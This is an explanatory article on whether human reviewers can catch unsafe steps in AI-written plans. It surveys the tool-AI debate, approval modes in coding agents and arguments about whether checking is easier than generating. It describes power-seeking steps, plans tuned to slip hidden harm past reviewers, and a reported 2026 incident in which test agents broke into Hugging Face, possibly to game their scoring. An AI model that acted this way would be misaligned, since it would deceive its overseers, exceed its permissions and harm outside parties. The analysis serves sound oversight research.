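# Can humans reliably screen AI-generated plans for unsafe content?

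## What is plan screening and where did the idea come from?

In plan screening, an AI writes a plan and a person reads it before anyone carries it out. Suppose a bakery owner asks an AI assistant how to cut her delivery costs. The assistant suggests four steps: merge the two morning rounds, move the largest customers to a weekly order, sign a contract with a courier, and give the assistant standing access to the bakery's bank account so that it can pay the courier on time. She approves the first three steps, crosses out the last and goes ahead. She could also have rejected the whole plan, in which case the AI would have had no effect beyond putting text on her screen.

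A plan here is a sequence of proposed steps written to reach a stated goal, with or without a forecast of their effects. The bakery owner is the reviewer, the person who approves or rejects the plan. The bank access is a small, easily spotted example of a power-seeking step, which gains resources, access or influence beyond what the stated goal requires. An unsafe plan is one that would cause serious harm if someone carried it out, even if nobody could see that harm from the text.

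People who worry about very capable AI have long found this arrangement attractive because an AI that acts on its own can do damage before anyone notices. If the AI only writes, a person can review the text before anyone acts on it. How much protection this gives depends on how well the reviewer spots unsafe content.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

The best-known version of the proposal came from Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Donors kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), a small research group that hoped to make future AI safe by working out which goals to build into it. Karnofsky argued about the institute's work with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, in a phone call on 10 May 2011 and then in six weeks of emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company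 Anthropic, was also on the call.

Karnofsky argued that if engineers can design a computer to calculate how the world would respond to different actions, they can design it to report the results without acting on them. His model was Google Maps. The user enters a destination, and the program returns instructions and shows what following them would lead to. The user can then add constraints or change the destination, and the program recalculates, but it does not drive the car.

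Karnofsky also sketched the program in a few lines of code. Let A be the set of possible actions, D the program's data, f(a, D) its forecast of what happens if someone takes action a, and U the score of an outcome under the user's request. The program searches A for the action with the highest U(f(a, D)) and displays that action, split into parts, with forecasts for different times and conditions. Both A and D stay fixed, so the program does not gather anything new. He thought that only f would have to do something that the people and computers of the day could not.

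A year later, Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, turned the sketch into definitions of a tool and an agent. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what the action is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions would also score well. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate the calculation from the execution, and leave out the execution, in nearly all existing software. For example, IBM's quiz program Watson spoke its answers aloud on *Jeopardy!* but could have listed its top candidates with their scores instead. He concluded that a tool ought to be the default picture of how a general AI would work. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a later review of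 the debate, credits him with introducing the distinction.

A tool is supposed to be safer partly because the user sees the options and their forecast consequences and can refuse all of them, but mainly because the program has no motive to deceive. Google Maps, for example, has no goal that tricking a driver would serve. Karnofsky allowed that a tool might misread a question and put the wrong option at the top, but he saw no reason to expect a deceptive display, and he thought it a category error to describe such a program as wanting anything.

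The reviewer therefore has a fairly easy job in his scheme. She catches misunderstandings and picks the option that suits her. She isn't expected to find harmful steps that the text makes hard to see, because he thought there would rarely be any. If he was wrong about that, her review becomes the main safeguard, which is a much bigger role than he gave it.

This is in some tension with another part of the same critique, which is pessimistic about expert checking. Karnofsky imagined the Singularity Institute finishing an agent with carefully designed goals, after 100 of the most intelligent and experienced people available had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail without feedback. A tool does allow some feedback, since people can try one suggestion, see what happens and ask again. But that eases the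 tension only for plans that people can try in pieces. If a plan does all its damage at once, its reviewer is in much the same position as the 100 experts.

Karnofsky expected a tool to be safe only if its user meant well and, in particular, was willing to be checked by other people. He told Tallinn that such a program would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. The sample goal in his Google Maps comparison was to become powerful. Both men regarded misuse as a serious danger. Screening by the user does not prevent it, since a user who asked for power will approve the power-seeking steps.

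Tallinn also pointed out that a short loop of extra code, feeding the program's reports straight into action, would turn the tool into an agent. Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely". Tallinn expected rival groups to face heavy pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky accepted that the pressure would exist but did not think it mattered much. Tallinn thought the risk within the program itself lay in the forecasting function. In an email in late June, he called it a rug that hid all the potential issues, and he wanted some assurance that the calculation would have no side effects. Karnofsky answered that people can imagine the results of an action without performing it, and that a computer could do the same.

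Tallinn eventually summarized the proposal as three claims that all had to be true: the first general AI would be a tool of this kind, it would have no side effects such as manipulative answers, and nobody would use it to build another sort of AI. He put the chance of all three being true at less than 10% based on the number of conditions alone, and probably less than 1% after considering other evidence. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but was close enough for their purposes.

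The two sides never agreed on terms either. The rival term was "oracle", which Nick Bostrom first suggested, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*. In 2012 Karnofsky insisted that a tool was different from an oracle. As he read the literature, an oracle was either an AI with dangerous goals that people had confined, or an AI with goals so well designed that it aimed to be helpful, while his tool had no goals at all. Yet in 2011 he had described the same idea to Tallinn as "a form of Oracle". Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, called the tool a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defined an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, which would make a tool one kind of oracle.

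Part of the disagreement is about how to classify AIs. Karnofsky classified them by what drives the program, while Armstrong and his co-authors classified them by their output. The second way is more useful for screening, because a reviewer sees only the output, and two very different programs could produce the same output. In this broad sense, a question-answering system, or oracle, is any AI whose only output is answers, including plans, which people may or may not act on.

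### Approving plans today

Anyone who asks a chatbot for a training schedule or a business plan already screens plans informally. Makers of coding agents, which are AI programs that write and change software for a user, have built the approval step into their products.

xAI's *Plan Mode* (updated in July 2026) describes an agent that looks through the user's code, drafts a plan, and opens a preview. The user can approve the plan, request changes, comment on particular lines, or quit, each with a single key. The preview appears even for users who have told the agent to approve everything else automatically. *Agent mode and Plan mode*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a similar feature in which the agent can only read and ask questions until it has produced a plan for the user to approve. The documentation for OpenAI's *Codex* says that the company's coding agent has an approval policy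 that determines when it must stop and ask. A reply on OpenAI's developer forum, *Plan Mode in Codex. Similar to Claude code*, adds that users can instruct the agent to propose a plan before it makes any changes.

These products are agents that need approval before acting, not tools in Karnofsky's sense, because the same program carries out the plan once the user approves it. The restrictions on what the agent can do before approval can also be incomplete. xAI warns that its plan mode blocks the agent's editing functions but not the command line, through which the agent can still write to files.

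Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a good test of Tallinn's prediction about waiting time. The September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists a plan mode that blocks edits until the user approves a plan, a manual mode that asks before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network, and an auto mode in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode is now the built-in default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still start in manual mode. Anthropic lists "reducing prompt fatigue" as one use for auto mode. In some settings, the prompt that asks a user to approve a command also includes an option to approve it and switch to auto mode. So human review is easy to get in 2026, but many customers of at least one leading company now have to choose it.

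### What "reliably" would mean

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake, approving an unsafe plan or rejecting a safe one, and it takes three numbers to describe her performance. Suppose she reads 100 plans, of which 10 are unsafe.

| | She approves | She rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Safe plans | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

Her miss rate, the share of unsafe plans that she approves, is 2 out of 10, or 20%. Her false alarm rate, the share of safe plans that she rejects, is 9 out of 90, or 10%. The base rate, the share of unsafe plans among all plans that reach her, is 10 out of 100, or 10%.

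The miss rate is informative only alongside the false alarm rate. A reviewer who rejects every plan never misses an unsafe one, but her false alarm rate is 100%. The base rate, meaning the share of plans that are unsafe, also matters because it affects how many of a reviewer's rejections are justified, even when her skill stays the same. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of unsafe plans and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones. If only 10 of 1,000 plans are unsafe, she catches 8 of them but also rejects 99 safe plans, so only 8 of her 107 rejections are justified. People whose plans she rejects will have good reason to think she is overcautious, and she may come to agree with them.

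Whether a 20% miss rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a miss does. Suppose the plans are travel bookings and a bad one wastes $300. At the rates in the table, 2 bookings in 100 go wrong, so the average loss is $6 per booking. A travel company could absorb that or insure against it, and most customers would never notice.

When a single approved plan could do irreversible harm, the relevant measure is the chance that even one unsafe plan gets through, not an average. Suppose that only 1 plan in 1,000 is unsafe and that the reviewer still misses 20% of unsafe plans. Each plan then has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being both unsafe and approved. Over 10,000 plans, the chance of at least one such approval is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000, or about 86%. To bring it below 1%, she would have to cut her miss rate to roughly 0.1%. This calculation treats each review as independent, which is not very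 realistic, because a blind spot that lets one unsafe plan through will tend to let similar ones through as well.

Whether humans can reliably screen plans depends on how much harm the plans could do. An ordinary attentive reader can screen bookings, but plans that could cause a catastrophe require a standard that few human checks have to meet. Three difficulties make that standard harder to reach. First, Karnofsky's program searches an enormous number of possible actions and displays the one that scores highest, so the reviewer never sees a typical plan. Second, she can read every line carefully and still not understand what the steps would do together. Third, the amount to read grows with every task that people give to an AI, while the reviewer's time does not.

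None of this would matter much if Karnofsky was right that a program built only to display its calculations has no reason to put anything harmful in them.

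## Why would a plan written as an answer contain anything unsafe?

A harmful step can end up in a plan without any motive behind it, though Karnofsky expected few harmful steps because a program like Google Maps has no motive to trick anyone. The stated goal may have left something out, so that a harmful step still scored well. The program's score may have depended on how the reader would react to the plan. Or training may have given the system aims its makers never intended, which is the only case where it makes much sense to talk about motives. These cases produce different kinds of unsafe plans, and an argument that rules out one often doesn't rule out the others.

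### Goals that leave something out

Karnofsky's program ranks actions by U, the score of their forecast outcomes. Anything missing from U doesn't affect the ranking, so the program will sacrifice any amount of it for a slightly better score. Suppose a mayor asks for a plan to reduce traffic deaths in her town as much as possible. Closing every road gets a perfect score, because it prevents all traffic deaths and she didn't mention that people need to get to work.

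Stuart Armstrong doubted that unsafe plans would be easy to spot. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), he imagined someone asking an AI tool to prevent human suffering. Defenders of such tools picture a list of two options, killing everyone and curing every disease, from which the reader picks the cure. Armstrong expected a very long list, full of different ways to kill or lobotomise people, and perhaps with no acceptable option. He thought even that list would be useful, since the programmers would see that the tool had misread the request and could correct it. But this only works if readers can tell what the options are, and he didn't expect the top entry to read "kill all humans". It would more likely be a set of instructions to implement some algorithm, fund a certain laboratory and email a certain politician.

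Some steps tend to appear in plans whatever the request is. A plan to shorten a hospital's waiting list, build a bridge or save a rare frog is more likely to succeed if it starts by securing a bigger budget, wider permissions and allies on the council, because all of these help when something goes wrong later. A program that ranks plans by their chance of success will therefore favour plans that gain resources, access and influence, even if power is not itself a goal. The bakery assistant's request for standing access to the bank account is a small example. The access would get the courier paid even when the owner was ill, and it would also be useful for many other things.

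Not every goal creates this pressure. Gaining power takes time and money, which may not be worthwhile for a small goal with a deadline. If the bakery owner asks for the cheapest courier who can start on Monday, winning over the town council first wouldn't improve any plan. The pressure grows when a goal is ambitious, takes years or asks for as much of something as possible. Unfortunately, people would most like a very capable AI's help with those same goals.

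In September 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, argued in writing about whether it makes a difference if an AI only writes plans. Ngo asked Yudkowsky to suppose that a system could plan much better than any human but only wrote its plans down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked how the system would select the plans that people saw. He gave the example of a system that designs microscopic machines, which are built starting from a DNA sequence. He saw no obvious gain in safety if a human reads the sequence and retypes it into an email to the laboratory, instead of the system sending it directly.

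He also suggested considering a system without a mind, such as a faulty time machine that produces whatever output will lead to more paperclips in the future. The machine has no desires, but if killing its builders would lead to more paperclips, it may produce an output that gets them killed. Whether an action leads to more paperclips is a fact about the world, so any strong enough search for such actions can find harmful ones. He therefore placed the danger in the search for plans that work, which happens before anyone carries them out. Having a human carry out the plan adds a step between the text and its effects.

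Nate Soares, who moderated the conversation, restated the argument as a point about the plans themselves. A document that makes almost anyone who follows it rich and admired, whatever obstacles come up, would have to include ways of noticing and overcoming those obstacles, including competitors. Such a document would be alarming no matter who or what wrote it. It would also tend to keep its followers on course when other people tried to stop them, because those people would be another obstacle and nothing inherent in the plan would exclude them.

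Yudkowsky agreed with Ngo that a planner that only ever works on hypothetical situations would be noticeably less dangerous, but added that it would become the dangerous kind as soon as someone gave it the real situation as input, with no other change. He also tied the danger to how hard a plan is to find. He said he could easily write a program that prints an instruction to go and save the world, and it would be perfectly safe but useless. He worried about the work needed to find a plan that people could not have found themselves. By that measure, a chatbot's training schedule is close to harmless.

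The retyping example is less convincing than it looks, because it assumes a reader who contributes nothing. That is fair for someone copying out a DNA sequence she can't interpret, but the bakery owner contributed something when she crossed out the fourth step. Yudkowsky was less sure about this in 2012, when he wrote in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that he had thought a good deal about what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but had not made much progress on saying it precisely. His argument does show that the harm can be in the text of a plan, but it doesn't settle how much of that harm a reader can remove.

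### Scores that depend on the reader

Karnofsky's program forecasts what will happen if someone carries out a plan. A slightly different program might forecast what will happen if it displays the plan. These forecasts are easy to confuse, but a displayed plan has effects only through its reader, who may reject it, misunderstand it or be persuaded by it. Here are three plans with invented scores, where a rejected plan scores zero.

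| Plan | Score if carried out | Chance that the reader approves | Score for displaying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Harmful in a way that is hard to see | 90 | 80% | 72 |
| Safe | 60 | 90% | 54 |

If the program ranks plans by the score it predicts for carrying them out, the openly harmful plan comes first. The reader rejects it and learns that something was wrong with her request. If the program ranks plans by the score it predicts for displaying them, it also has to predict whether she will approve each one, so the openly harmful plan drops to the bottom. The top plan is then harmful in a way that she will probably miss, even though nobody told the program to deceive her.

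A commenter on *Tools versus agents* pointed out that counting the reader's reaction might push the AI towards misleading plans, but might also make the plans more reasonable, because a plan to kill everyone achieves nothing if no operator will accept it. The table shows both effects. Counting her reaction removes the harms that she reliably recognises and favours the ones that she doesn't.

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* considers three objectives that programmers might choose to avoid the problem, and each fails for a different reason.

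Suppose the system aims for the outcome that it predicts the human would consider best. Nothing in this objective rewards telling the truth. If a man asks how to get fit, the system might tell him that he will have a heart attack by spring unless he runs every day. The forecast is false, but it gets him to run, and the outcome scores well. The system has lied to him for his own good if it predicted his opinion correctly, but otherwise it may have misled him into doing something he would have refused.

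Suppose instead that the system maximises the accuracy of the human's understanding. This seems to rule out lying, but it can still reward forecasts that come true only because the reader believes them. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a man asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The system replies that he will soon die and that nothing can prevent it. He believes this and ends his life, which makes the forecast true. The disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing. As a comment in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* explains, this answer wins because it is cheap and technically correct, not because the man dies.

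The last candidate was the human's happiness. The highest score would then go to whatever text leaves the reader happiest, and Yudkowsky pointed out that this might be a text that persuades the reader to take drugs.

Yudkowsky argued that a programmer has to turn the English phrase "just make suggestions" into a precise objective before a machine can follow it, and that the obvious attempts have high-scoring answers that nobody wants. He did not claim that any of these failures was certain, and three bad objectives don't prove that every objective is bad. A designer could also combine them, and a system that had to be accurate and also produce a good outcome would not give the answer about the disease. But the designer would then have to define a good outcome, which brings back the problem of goals that leave something out.

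Armstrong added that people can stop a plan halfway. He imagined one that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could start carrying it out itself. A tool would not propose it, because its readers would become suspicious after the first two deaths and stop, and the plan would fail. By the same reasoning, the tool would favour plans that people can't stop, or won't want to stop until it is too late. Armstrong called such plans seductive. In the extreme case, the tool might keep adjusting its list of options to its readers' reactions until only one was left, so attractive that they felt compelled to take it. He offered this as a possibility to bear in mind, and judging how realistic it is depends partly on the results of experiments on persuasion.

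His other point is that a plan draws on whatever resources are available, including the AI that wrote it. Almost any plan will work better if a very capable AI supervises it, so under the best-scoring plans, people will keep returning to the AI for the next step. Those plans might also include building another AI or lifting some of the restrictions on the first one. This can happen even if the AI has no preference for being used and nobody is seduced.

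A mild version would look like ordinary good advice. If the bakery assistant ends its plan by telling the owner to upload her sales figures every week for review, she would probably be right to agree. But after a year of such plans, the assistant may be making most of the bakery's decisions without her ever having chosen that.

These concerns apply even if a system doesn't explicitly predict how its reader will respond. Ngo expected Yudkowsky to argue that developers who train a planner by giving feedback on its plans can't be sure it learns to write good plans rather than plans that get good feedback. Yudkowsky agreed that selecting plans that get a human to press "approve" still means selecting them for their consequences. Companies already train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which creates some pressure to please the reader.

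### Aims left over from training

Karnofsky imagined a program whose parts people had designed and understood. Developers instead train today's leading systems, using a computer to adjust billions of numbers until the outputs score well. Nobody writes the resulting procedure or can fully work it out from the numbers.

Armstrong suggested in 2012 that it might be impossible to develop a very capable AI without giving it goals at some stage. The developers would then have to be sure they had removed those goals. If fragments remained, the supposed tool would really be an agent using its readers to carry out its plans.

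Yudkowsky explained how such aims might arise by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors only for passing on their genes, but it produced people who want food, sex and status rather than as many descendants as possible. Those things used to go along with having descendants. Similarly, heavy training on one measure may produce a system that pursues something else that went along with that measure during training. For a planner, that could be approval, or something nobody has a word for.

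When a harmful step comes from an incomplete goal, it does help with the stated goal, so a reviewer who asks what the step is for will get a sensible answer. The bank access, for example, would get the courier paid. A step that serves some other aim may contribute nothing to the stated goal, and then the same question could expose it. This helps only a little, because many power-seeking steps would serve both the stated goal and the other aim.

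### Three reasons to expect less trouble

Karnofsky replied that a tool has no motives. A commenter on *Tools versus agents* said more exactly that a tool only reports which plans would maximise the score if someone carried them out, and doesn't try to maximise the score through the output itself. For a program that works this way, the reply addresses the concerns about the reader's reaction and leftover aims. It doesn't address the concern about a goal that leaves something out, because a program can misread a request without having any motive. The reply is also weaker for trained systems, because whether they have aims depends on what their training produced, not on whether they are called tools.

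Drexler (2019) gave a more detailed answer in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each built for a limited task, and that planning could be one of them. He separated two objectives that correspond to the two scores in the table above. A system optimised for results can score better by manipulating its client's decision, because the results depend on that decision. A system optimised for results *given* that the client takes a certain action gains nothing from such manipulation, because it treats the action as settled before it works out the results. Developers who want honest advice can build the second kind of system.

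Drexler would also avoid using a single score. Because an AI can't be certain what people prefer, he thought it should present several options with their benefits, drawbacks and risks, and leave out only those that another option beats or equals on every count. Readers could then weigh the options themselves. This makes an incomplete goal less dangerous, because nobody has to decide in advance how much a life or a forest is worth. But it helps only with the drawbacks listed, and the list might also omit the mayor's forgotten commuters.

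His last suggestion was to divide the work among components, with some producing designs and others comparing and testing them. Developers would select each component for how well it did its own job. Time spent on anything else would make a component less efficient, so selection should remove such behavior. No component would have the job of improving the world as a whole.

Drexler applied this to an example from Soares, in which someone tells a superintelligent system to cure cancer and the system steals resources, covers the land with robotic laboratories and kidnaps people to experiment on. He replied that it is hard to see developers treating cancer research as one task for one system. It consists of many tasks, from modelling cells to allocating money, and kidnapping people would not help a component whose task is to predict how a protein folds. Funders, ethics rules and regulators also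 already oversee much of the research.

This argument gives strong reason to think people could build planning systems without the second and third problems, but weaker reason to think they will. Drexler conceded this, writing that human oversight alone would not prevent enormous problems, since a system that gives people what they think they want can still do harm. He also expected that competition for customers might favour perversely seductive systems, much as it already favours false viral news and food that makes people hungrier. Current products also don't follow his design very closely, since a coding agent usually carries out the plan it drafted.

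Ngo replied that AI systems might become far better than people at research while still being fairly bad at gaining power. He thought that humans are good at seeking power largely because evolution rewarded them for it, and that training an AI on mathematics or science rewards power-seeking much less. If he was right, people could for a time ask for extremely useful plans, including plans for making later systems safe, without much danger. He wondered whether developers could train a system to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan.

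Yudkowsky answered that a system capable of designing microscopic machines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time on how to kill its operators. He thought that making very good plans overlapped with gaining power, much as a system trained to drive only red cars would also learn to drive blue ones because the skill is nearly the same. He presented this as the default outcome rather than a law, and he allowed that an AI might become superhuman at proving theorems without becoming dangerous. Ngo objected that Yudkowsky put too much trust in one very general abstraction.

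Much of the dispute is about how good a plan has to be to be worth asking for. Yudkowsky had in mind a plan that would stop everyone else in the world from building a dangerous AI, and he believed that finding one required abilities well above the human level. Ngo was thinking first of scientific advances and new wealth. If Ngo is right about the timing, people can safely ask for a lot of valuable plans, but they can't learn from his argument when to stop asking. Some of his evidence is also out of date. He pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which had broad knowledge but didn't stay coherent on longer tasks.

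### The Hugging Face incident

By 2026 AI agents could carry out attacks that nobody had asked for. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its agents when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The obvious explanation is that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. Or they may have been trying to find out how its scoring program worked.

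Either would fit the argument about incomplete goals well. Knowing the answers to a test, or how it is scored, helps with almost any test, just as money helps with almost any plan, and a score that measures only success at hacking tasks doesn't reflect what happens to a company outside the test. But leftover aims could also explain the break-in. Training that rewards high scores may leave a system with a general habit of looking for whatever produces the score, which it could carry into situations where nobody wants it. The break-in alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

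The incident is only indirect evidence about question-answering systems, because these agents could act and were taking a hacking test, not writing a plan for a person to approve. It shows that current training methods can produce systems that carry out break-ins nobody asked for, but not whether the same systems would include a break-in in a written plan or how noticeable it would be there.

### How visible the harm is

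Unsafe content varies a lot in how easily a reader can spot it, whatever its source. Suppose a hospital asks an AI for a plan to shorten its waiting list for surgery. The invented examples below are ordered from easiest to hardest to spot.

| Unsafe content | What the plan says | What a reviewer needs in order to see it |
|---|---|---|
| An openly harmful step | Cancel all operations on patients over 80 | Ordinary decency |
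| A harmful side effect | Move half the night nurses to the day shift | Knowledge of what night nurses notice and prevent |
| An ordinary-looking power-seeking step | Let the scheduling system reassign staff at all six hospitals in the region | A sense of how much authority the task requires |
| An omitted precaution | Start using a new drug-dispensing machine on Monday (with no trial period beside the old method) | Knowledge of what a good plan would have included |
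| Harm from several plans together | Keep less blood in stock and borrow from nearby hospitals when it runs low | Sight of the other hospitals' plans |

Only the first of these is obviously wrong. Any reviewer can see the change to the nurses' shifts, but the plan may not include the harm it causes on the wards at three in the morning. The staffing step is hard to judge for a different reason. It might help, since a system that can move surgeons between hospitals will probably shorten the waiting list. The reviewer has to decide whether shortening one hospital's list justifies giving the system authority over six hospitals, and reasonable people could disagree.

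With the dispensing machine, the reviewer has no sentence to cross out because the problem is an omission. She has to compare the plan with her own idea of a complete one to notice what is missing, which is hard in a field she doesn't know well.

Incomplete goals can produce any of these, including openly harmful steps. When a system is scored on reviewers' approval, openly harmful steps should become rarer because reviewers reject them, but the other kinds may remain. A reviewer who stops seeing openly harmful steps therefore can't tell from that alone whether the plans have become safer or the harm has moved to places where she is less likely to look.

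The plan to keep less blood in stock may be sound for one hospital. But if all six hospitals adopt it, each relies on reserves the others have given up, and a serious motorway accident could leave the whole region short. Six careful reviewers, each reading only her own hospital's plan, could all approve it without making a mistake they could have noticed.

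## Is a plan easier to check than to make?

People routinely judge work they could not have done themselves. Someone who can't cook can still tell that a soup is too salty, and a patient who knows no dentistry can tell that her toothache has gone. If plans are like this, a reviewer could screen plans from an AI much more capable than she is, because she would only have to check them.

Some plans are clearly easier to check than to make. Suppose the bakery owner has 20 customers and wants one delivery round that visits all of them in at most 60 kilometres. A van could visit 20 customers in about 2.4 quintillion orders, so finding a short enough round may be very hard. Once the assistant has proposed one, she only has to check that it includes every customer and that its 21 distances add up to no more than 60 kilometres.

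*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a more extreme case. Nobody can in practice recover two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Internet security depends on this difference. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei) adds the examples of Sudoku puzzles and large websites. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. The website is a weaker example than the primes, because a visitor can see that her photos load but not whether strangers can open the ones she marked private.

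### The comparison with NP

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. More exactly, the answer to a question x is yes if and only if there is some evidence w for which a checking program V gives V(x, w) = 1. Both the length of w and the running time of V must grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. For the delivery round, x is the map with its 60-kilometre limit, w is the proposed order of visits, and V checks that w includes every customer and that the total distance is within the limit.

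Within NP, the class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given the evidence. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP are different, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

John Wentworth, who does theoretical research on making AI pursue the goals people intend, thinks this belief has misled people about checking in general. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he pointed out that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the comparison just shows that checking is easier than making for those problems. The delivery round is one of them because V exists and everybody trusts it, but nobody has written V for a plan to reform a hospital.

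A plan's safety is hard to check even when people agree on what counts as harm. One correct description of how the plan would cause serious harm is enough to show that it is unsafe, but showing that it is safe requires ruling out every way it could cause such harm. A commenter on Wentworth's post made this point about hidden dangers in a plan, and suspected that some questions would be even harder, such as whether a series of actions is the first half of a bid for power. To answer that, a reviewer would have to consider how other people might respond, what the follow-up to each response would be, and so on through many rounds.

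### What Christiano and his critics disagree about

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect a very capable AI to kill everyone, and several concern checking its answers. He argued that such an AI would search among options that people never consider. The effects of its answers would also depend on how the whole world works, and he thought nobody understands the world well enough to read an answer and tell whether its effects will be good.

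He argued that people don't currently know how to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI, so a plan that managed it would have to use something they don't know, and they couldn't trace its results. If people can foresee everything a plan will do, the AI that wrote it must be weaker than they are in that field. His example was an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could study the complete design and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics that nobody had discovered.

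The step from what people can't invent to what they can't understand is rather hasty. Plenty of students can follow a proof they would never have found. The thirteenth-century reader could also build the machine and feel the cold air without understanding it at all.

Paul Christiano, who worked on training language models from human feedback at OpenAI before founding his own research group, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky's claim about checking was "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience of research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". When a commenter asked for examples, he said that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one, and that confirming quantum mechanics as a good explanation of known phenomena is much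 easier than coming up with it. He also cited software, provided the checker can use it, see good tests and get clear explanations, and computer chips, especially if the checker can run experiments on them.

Those conditions matter a lot for plans, because a reviewer has to judge a plan before anyone has carried it out, whereas a buyer can test a chip before relying on it.

Jan Leike, who led work on AI alignment at OpenAI, also argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation. He called this a very general principle and said it held for alignment research too. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he said that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but that if an AI points to a possible bug, a person can much more easily tell whether it is real.

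In an argument below his post, Wentworth gave a counterexample to the idea that checking is easy: a program that stops. Anyone can write one by having it print a word and end, but no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Christiano replied that a reviewer doesn't need such a method, because she can refuse any program that won't obviously stop and ask for a simpler one. Similarly, if she wanted a pile of sand more than six inches tall and got one that was barely taller, she could ask for more sand instead of buying a better ruler.

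Sending work back helps only if the reviewer notices that something is doubtful, and Wentworth worried about an adversary who searches for work that looks fine to her but isn't. He also doubted Christiano's everyday examples, arguing that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If a missed error carried a death sentence, he wrote, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that, on those terms, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He thought a meaningful chance of catching cheating was enough for delegating work to AI.

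He also thought people could nearly always confirm a fault once someone had shown it to them. He looked at entries to a contest for computer programs that seem innocent but misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once it was pointed out. Wentworth was less sure, and offered juries as evidence that ordinary people often can't tell which of two lawyers has found the flaw in the other's case. Another commenter replied that juries may go wrong for other reasons, such as getting unclear instructions or choosing to ignore them.

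An episode from the history of mathematics supports both men. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood pointed out a gap. Experts had missed a fault that nobody had tried to hide, but they could recognise it once Heawood had found it.

Christiano and his critics therefore ask different things of a reviewer. Christiano needs her to recognise faults that someone points out and to reject plans that nobody can explain, while Yudkowsky and Wentworth need her to establish that no serious fault remains. A commenter asked Christiano how the first leads to the second. People can fix each problem that an AI points out, but eventually somebody has to believe the claim that there are no more.

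Christiano's standard is good enough for travel bookings. It isn't enough by itself when missing one fault could cause irreversible harm, unless the person or program looking for faults finds practically all of them. Safety then depends mostly on that person or program.

Some of the disagreement is also about words. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth guessed that Christiano believes checking is generally easy. Wentworth believed that most things in his own house, from the refrigerator to the carpet, were worse than they needed to be in ways he had never noticed, because he didn't know what to look for. For example, his neck used to get sore at his desk, and it took him some time to work out that the screen was at the wrong height or angle. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who shares much of Christiano's view, objected that checking a thing can be easier than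 making it without being easy. A flawed refrigerator is evidence against the claim that checking is easier than making only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaw.

Shah's logic is right, but a reviewer needs the second claim more than the first. If a team would need 1,000 years to devise a plan, and checking it takes a hundredth as long, the check still takes ten years.

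Wentworth added in the same discussion that his argument doesn't require most properties to be hard to check, only one that people can't survive without. The problem can arise even if the AI isn't working against its users, though it is worse if the AI is. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a survey of what could go wrong when people hand safety research to AI, starts with the problem of evaluating work from non-adversarial AIs.

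### A chess move and a DNA sequence

In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky gave two examples of answers that people would have to take on faith. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to make suggestions and explain them. Yudkowsky asked what the explanation would look like if the tool were Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If its advice to a player is to move a pawn or lose the game, the true explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations, each ending in a position that a formula has scored.

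She could read very little of this. If each player has about 30 legal moves at every turn, there are 30^6, or 729 million, ways to play the next six moves, three by each side. Reading one continuation per second without a break would take her about 23 years. A good chess program skips most of these lines, but she would then have to check that it was right to skip them.

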